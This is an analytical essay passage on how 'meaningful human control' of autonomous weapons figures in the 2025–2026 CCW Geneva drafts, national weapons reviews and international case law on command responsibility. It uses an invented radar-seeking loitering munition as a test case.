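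One paragraph of the December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), permits the use of autonomous weapons only in accordance with humanitarian law, including the three targeting rules. Under the next paragraph, context-appropriate human judgement and control is "needed to ensure" compliance. This makes control a means of obeying the targeting rules, much as SIPRI and the ICRC describe it. On this reading, a commander who does everything those rules require has no further duty.

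But the draft also listed limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The targeting rules contain no general cap on how long a weapon may search or how often it may strike. The limits would add nothing if they were only examples of good precautions. But if commanders had to set them in every case, somebody who launched the truck munition without a cap on the number of strikes would break the rule even if every strike was lawful. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the group's chair had moved human control from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to these weapons, which favours the stricter reading.

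The chair circulated a new draft in July 2026. The ICRC (2026) commented in August that paragraph 36 of the draft required human judgement and control and set out four specific measures to implement this. Paragraph 32 separately prohibited weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The ICRC read this prohibition, together with a requirement of predictability and reliability, as implementing the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The draft thus separated the human's task from the weapon's properties, but the prohibition still depended on existing law for its content.

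July's wording was not final either. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists a revised draft of 3 September, and the group adopted its final report by consensus the next day. The Turkish statement shows that control and human judgement stayed in the text, but also that a state could accept those words while denying that they created any new obligation.

The ICRC wanted the text to do more than restate the law. In presenting its August paper, the ICRC (2026) asked states to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and to restrict other autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks. The second restriction would change the answer to the test case. The requisitioned trucks are military objectives only because of their current use, so the strike would be unlawful even if every passenger was a soldier and no civilian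 was near. A lawyer could conclude this without deciding whether anybody's control was "meaningful".

### The 2026 Review Conference

The final report went to the convention's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. There, the ICRC urged states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control", the phrase that the expert group's drafts had replaced.

Farge's Reuters report, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), says around 100 countries supported legally binding rules within a short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and on 21 November they agreed to two more years of talks to develop new rules, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding. According to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), the conference chair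 said the states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument in that period. If they settle for a political declaration, its wording on control might influence how lawyers interpret constant care, but it would not by itself make the attack on the truck unlawful.

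## Could weapons reviewers and courts apply the test?

If states wrote human control into a treaty, weapons reviewers and courts would have to apply it to specific weapons and attacks. Reviewers would apply it first, because they examine a weapon before anyone fires it. Courts would hear only cases in which an attack went wrong and someone had the evidence and the will to pursue it.

### How weapons reviews work in practice

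Article 36 of the Protocol leaves each state to organise its own reviews. In Britain, serving lawyers from the three armed services do the work at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre. In the United States, lawyers from the service acquiring the weapon do it. These lawyers read the technical file and trial results, consult engineers or doctors if needed, and check the armed forces' intended use of the weapon against the law. A SIPRI event that UNODA lists for March 2026 placed these reviews in the procurement phase, when the buyer also specifies how people will interact with the system. This is a good time for a lawyer to object because the manufacturer can still change the design.

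Outsiders seldom learn the result of a weapons review. The treaty does not require states to publish their reviews, most states keep them secret, and only a minority have confirmed that they have a standing procedure. Australia has convened three expert meetings since 2023 at which governments described their methods to each other, but a government can do that without revealing what it decided about a particular weapon.

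States outside the Protocol may review weapons too. The United States has never ratified it, but began reviewing its weapons in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. Crootof notes that many lawyers consider review a duty under customary law, reasoning that a state that may not use illegal weapons must find out which weapons are illegal. But according to a United Nations transcript, the delegate of Türkiye, which is also outside the Protocol, told the Geneva expert group in September 2026 that accepting the group's text on reviews did not mean accepting it as settled customary law.

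Crootof hopes that states will make "meaningful human control" more concrete by applying it in their weapons reviews, but lawyers in one country cannot follow a precedent that another country keeps secret.

### Why human control is hard to review

A reviewer can apply only the rules that bind the reviewer's own state. Human control is not yet a separate binding rule, so a reviewer who thinks a weapon leaves people too little control can reject it only if that defect also breaks an existing rule. A government can set itself a stricter standard. In *Command Responsibility*, Matthew Miller, an American army lawyer, quotes a 2012 Pentagon directive that told designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive is policy, so a later administration can rewrite it.

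Timing is a bigger problem, because control depends largely on how people later use the weapon. A munition may be under close control when it searches an empty desert for ten minutes after scouts have checked the area, but may not be when it searches a suburb for two hours.

Reviewers can partly address this by attaching conditions to their approval and by reviewing a weapon again after it changes. The December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS called for a new review when a modification significantly affects how a weapon selects or engages targets, or its expected effects. This matters for software because an update can change what a weapon recognises without changing its hardware. The draft also said that a system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Otherwise, the weapon in use might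 differ from the one the reviewer approved.

Testing can supply some of the missing evidence. According to Miller, trials should show how often a system mistakes civilian objects for military ones. Only an extreme error rate would make the weapon inherently indiscriminate, but a lower rate can still limit where commanders may use it.

However, trials do not show what error rate is acceptable, and no rule of humanitarian law sets a maximum. If a weapon makes no mistakes in 100 trials, its true error rate could still be almost 3 percent, at the commonly used 95 percent confidence level. That figure holds only for conditions like those of the trials.

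### One munition, four tests

In an invented example, a loitering munition carries one warhead and stores the signatures of six types of air-defence radar. The operator sets a search area of up to 20 by 20 kilometres and a time limit of up to two hours. When the munition finds a matching radar, it alerts the operator, who has ten seconds to cancel the attack. If the enemy jams the link, the munition attacks anyway.

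Two lawyers review it separately, first under the readings of Crootof's imaginary states X, Y and Z and then under a treaty with fixed limits. The numbers in the last row are also invented.

| Test | What the reviewers must find | Result | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State X | An informed person approves every strike | Fails, because the munition can strike without approval | Yes |
| State Y | An operator can watch the weapon and veto its actions | Depends on whether ten seconds and a link that the enemy can jam are enough | Perhaps not |
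| State Z | The original programming provides control | Passes | Yes |
| Fixed limits | Listed military radars only, and at most 500 square kilometres, three hours and one strike per launch | Passes | Yes, if they accept the evidence that it recognises only those radars |

Under the same treaty, which leaves "meaningful human control" undefined, the munition would be illegal in State X and legal in State Z. Reviewers within each state would agree with each other, but that is weak evidence that their test is workable. State X's reviewers would stop agreeing if the manufacturer added an approval button, because they would then have to decide whether an operator who sees an icon on a map is "informed". State Z's reviewers agree because hardly any weapon could fail their test.

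The fixed limits are easier to apply because reviewers would not have to decide what "meaningful" means. If the treaty allowed only 100 square kilometres, both reviewers would reject the munition, or approve it on condition that the software refused any area larger than 10 by 10 kilometres.

But fixed limits are crude. The same 400-square-kilometre limit would apply to open sea and to a city. Twenty munitions launched side by side could search 8,000 square kilometres while each stayed within its limits, unless the treaty also defined what counts as one attack. Some radars guide both military and civilian aircraft, so the list of permitted targets would still need legal judgement. The targeting rules would have to cover whatever the fixed limits did not.

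The Geneva text contains no such numbers. In the transcript of the group's last session, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC's delegate pointed out that the proposed control measures set no maximum area or time. The delegate added that two of the measures require only that users be able to do certain things, not that they always do them.

That idea suits reviewers well because they can check, before the munition is used, whether users can limit its area and time of operation. Miller likewise treats the ability to set those limits as the minimum. Two reviewers should get the same answer, and the commander, who knows the ground, chooses the actual limits. The weakness is that a munition that can be set to search a small area may also be set to search an enormous one.

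Delegates also disagreed about whether a weapon had to satisfy every measure. The ICRC considered them all required, even if the details varied. Canada did not regard them as existing obligations, or as obligations that all had to be met together. A Canadian reviewer could therefore approve a weapon that a reviewer following the ICRC would reject. Singapore objected to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate called this impossible in practice and gave air defence as an example.

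Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tried to make the concept usable by joining five elements into one framework. The first is awareness, which means that the operator and the commander understand the weapon and the situation on the ground. Awareness informs "weaponeering", the military term for matching a weapon and its settings to a target, and "context control", which restricts the circumstances in which the weapon operates. Awareness and context control together allow the fourth element, prediction of what the weapon will do, and these processes lead to the fifth, accountability. Kwik adds that awareness can fail if the person in control is badly trained, trusts the machine too much or knows too little about the surroundings.

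A commander could use this framework to plan an attack. For the radar munition, that would mean learning which civilian radars confuse it, setting the search area to exclude the airport, and then estimating what the munition is likely to hit. A reviewer could use part of the framework by checking whether the training and the software make those steps possible. But the elements are matters of degree, so two reviewers could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether there is enough control.

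### What the Geneva text adds on reviews

The December 2025 draft said that states "should" conduct legal reviews, "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots (2026) objected in March that Article 36 already requires reviews, and asked the group to delete the second phrase so the section could become the basis for legal rules.

The text the group adopted in September used a stronger verb. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate listed paragraph 37, on legal reviews, among those worded with "must", according to the United Nations transcript. The day before, the chair had said that new wording for the paragraph addressed concerns over "varying national obligations", according to the transcript for 3 September. Türkiye then put on record that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. Under that reading, "must" adds nothing new for a reviewer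 to apply.

The group also removed language that a reviewer could have used. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version dropped references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Engineers can at least partly test those properties before a weapon enters service. The chair later said that the text still required people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, which preserves some of that idea.

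In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the blog EJIL: Talk!, the international lawyer Aurel Sari found a different problem in paragraph 25 of the text. The paragraph describes an autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together", while earlier drafts had said "functionally integrated". Under the old wording, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording is looser and covers any combination "capable of" finding and attacking a target. Sari argues that sensors and other parts of a military network might therefore count as components of a weapon, and so need review under Article 36, merely because they may feed data to it.

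For the radar munition, this could mean reviewing a surveillance drone that sometimes gives it a search area. If different sensors supplied that area each day, the reviewer would not know in advance which combination to test. Sari does not claim that states intended this, and the chair said the new phrase meant the same as the old one. A description in a non-binding report also cannot change what Article 36 covers. But the wider reading makes some sense, because a reviewer who looked only at the munition might miss the component most likely to cause a mistake.

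The November 2026 Review Conference gave reviewers no new rule to apply. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that states did not even agree to "negotiate" one, because Russia refused to accept that word. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate had said that human control was important but that states should choose its forms and methods themselves, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. If that view prevails, reviewers in different states can all continue their current practices.

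### How courts judge control over people

Judges already have experience distinguishing real control from formal control. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a court can convict a commander for crimes that subordinates committed, but only if the commander had "effective control" over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

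In the Čelebići case, about a prison camp in Bosnia, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia defined effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. The judges convicted Zdravko Mucić, who in practice ran the camp, whatever his formal appointment. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, a more senior figure, because he had no command authority over the camp. "Effective" therefore qualified "control" in much the same way that campaigners want "meaningful" to, and the judges decided whether control was effective by looking at who could actually stop the abuse.

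International courts also use control to decide when a state must answer for an armed group that is not formally part of its forces, but they have disagreed about how much control is needed. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the United States would be responsible for the contra rebels' violations only if it had "effective control" of the particular operations in which they took place. Financing, training and equipping the rebels, selecting their targets and even planning whole operations were not enough. In *Tadić* (1999), the Yugoslavia tribunal required only "overall control" of an organised group, which meant helping to plan and supervise its military activity as well as funding or equipping it. In 2007, the International Court of Justice kept its stricter test for state responsibility, but accepted that the looser one might suit the question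 in *Tadić* of whether a conflict was international.

These cases suggest that courts can work with a vague word like "control" once they know what must be controlled and why. The courts disagreed partly because *Nicaragua* concerned control of operations and *Tadić* concerned control of a group. The campaigners similarly disagree about whether people must control each attack or the weapon as a whole.

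The tests do not carry over to machines so easily. The contras could disobey Washington, so the Court had to decide whether their acts counted as acts of the United States. That question does not arise with a munition, because the soldier who launches it already belongs to the state's armed forces. The launch is therefore the state's act, whether or not anyone could control the munition afterwards. Read literally, *Nicaragua* would also give an odd result, because a commander who chooses the type of target and plans the whole mission has done roughly what the Court found insufficient to establish control.

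Miller makes the most direct attempt to apply command responsibility to autonomous weapons. He defines meaningful human control as the control necessary for responsible command, and points out that commanders don't control every shot their human troops fire. In his view, commanders need to understand the weapon and explain it to their forces, limit at least where and when it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected.

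In his example, an autonomous weapon hunts tanks and makes slightly more false identifications than a person would. The commander can send it to stretches of road far from towns, at hours with little civilian traffic, and put up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Closer to a town, she may also need to program no-fire areas, or have a person supervise. If the enemy might jam the supervisor's link, she must be able to decide in advance whether the weapon carries on or stops.

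A court could compare the limits the commander set with what the trials had shown. The analogy is weaker on punishment, because a commander cannot discipline a munition and can only investigate it, restrict it or stop using it.

### When the munition hits a bus

Suppose the invented munition mistakes the collision-warning radar on a civilian bus for an air-defence radar and kills thirty passengers. The International Criminal Court's statute does not make losing control of a weapon a crime, so a prosecutor there would normally have to prove that somebody intentionally directed an attack at civilians, or launched an attack knowing that it would cause clearly excessive civilian harm.

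If the commander knew that the munition often attacked buses and sent it over a busy road anyway, the prosecutor might succeed. Conviction would be much harder if the commander had not read the test report. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as enough to convict someone of unlawful attacks on civilians, but the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge. If nothing in the tests had indicated the fault, it might be impossible to convict anyone.

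Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that a duty of meaningful human control would close this "accountability gap", because a person would be in control and could be held liable. Stop Killer Robots told the expert group in March 2026 that meaningful accountability depends on meaningful control. Crootof disagrees, because a well-trained operator may make an informed decision to launch a thoroughly tested weapon that then does something unforeseen. A court would know who was in control, but could not convict that person under international criminal law unless they had acted wilfully.

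Crootof seems right about the law as it stands. Even State X's rule would not guarantee a conviction, since an operator might look at the bus, honestly mistake it for a radar vehicle and approve the strike. But a treaty could require states to punish breaches of the control rule itself. Fixed limits would then help prosecutors a great deal, because it is easier to prove that a commander set a four-hour search when the law allowed three than to prove what the commander was thinking. Human Rights Watch's argument works best for a rule with fixed limits and penalties for breaching them.

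Miller replies to Crootof that any weapon's failure is truly unforeseeable only the first time it happens. A satellite-guided bomb, for example, may also go astray because of an unexpected fault. The commander must then have the failure investigated, and may be criminally liable for continuing to use that type of bomb while ignoring the danger.

This reply has two problems. First, complex software may fail in a new way each time, so it is not clear that a strike on a bus would make a later strike on an ambulance foreseeable. Second, command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes their subordinates commit, and a munition cannot commit a crime. If no person committed one, the doctrine does not apply, even with its lower standard of "should have known." Miller adds that investigators will need AI whose decisions they can understand, which makes the removal of references to explainability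 and traceability from the Geneva text more significant.

Crootof and Miller argue from hypothetical incidents, not decided cases about autonomous weapons. Crootof's solution relies less on criminal courts. Under her system of "war torts", states would be liable for serious violations of humanitarian law and compensate the victims, much as a company may owe damages for an accident that was not a crime. She also wants the system to deter violations and improve the formal ways of recognising that a state was at fault.

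States are already responsible for their armed forces' wrongful acts, but this does little for the passengers' families, who usually cannot sue a foreign state over its military operations. War torts could give them a remedy, depending on what counts as a violation. Crootof thinks an autonomous weapon's unforeseen act could be a serious violation even if nobody acted wilfully. Miller thinks a comparable guidance error is probably not a violation, because the commander and the pilot reasonably relied on the technology. If he is right, a scheme limited to violations would pay the families nothing when everybody had been careful, and states would have to accept liability without fault for the families to be compensated. The families would then need to show only whose munition it was and what it hit, and no court would have to decide whether anybody's control had been meaningful.
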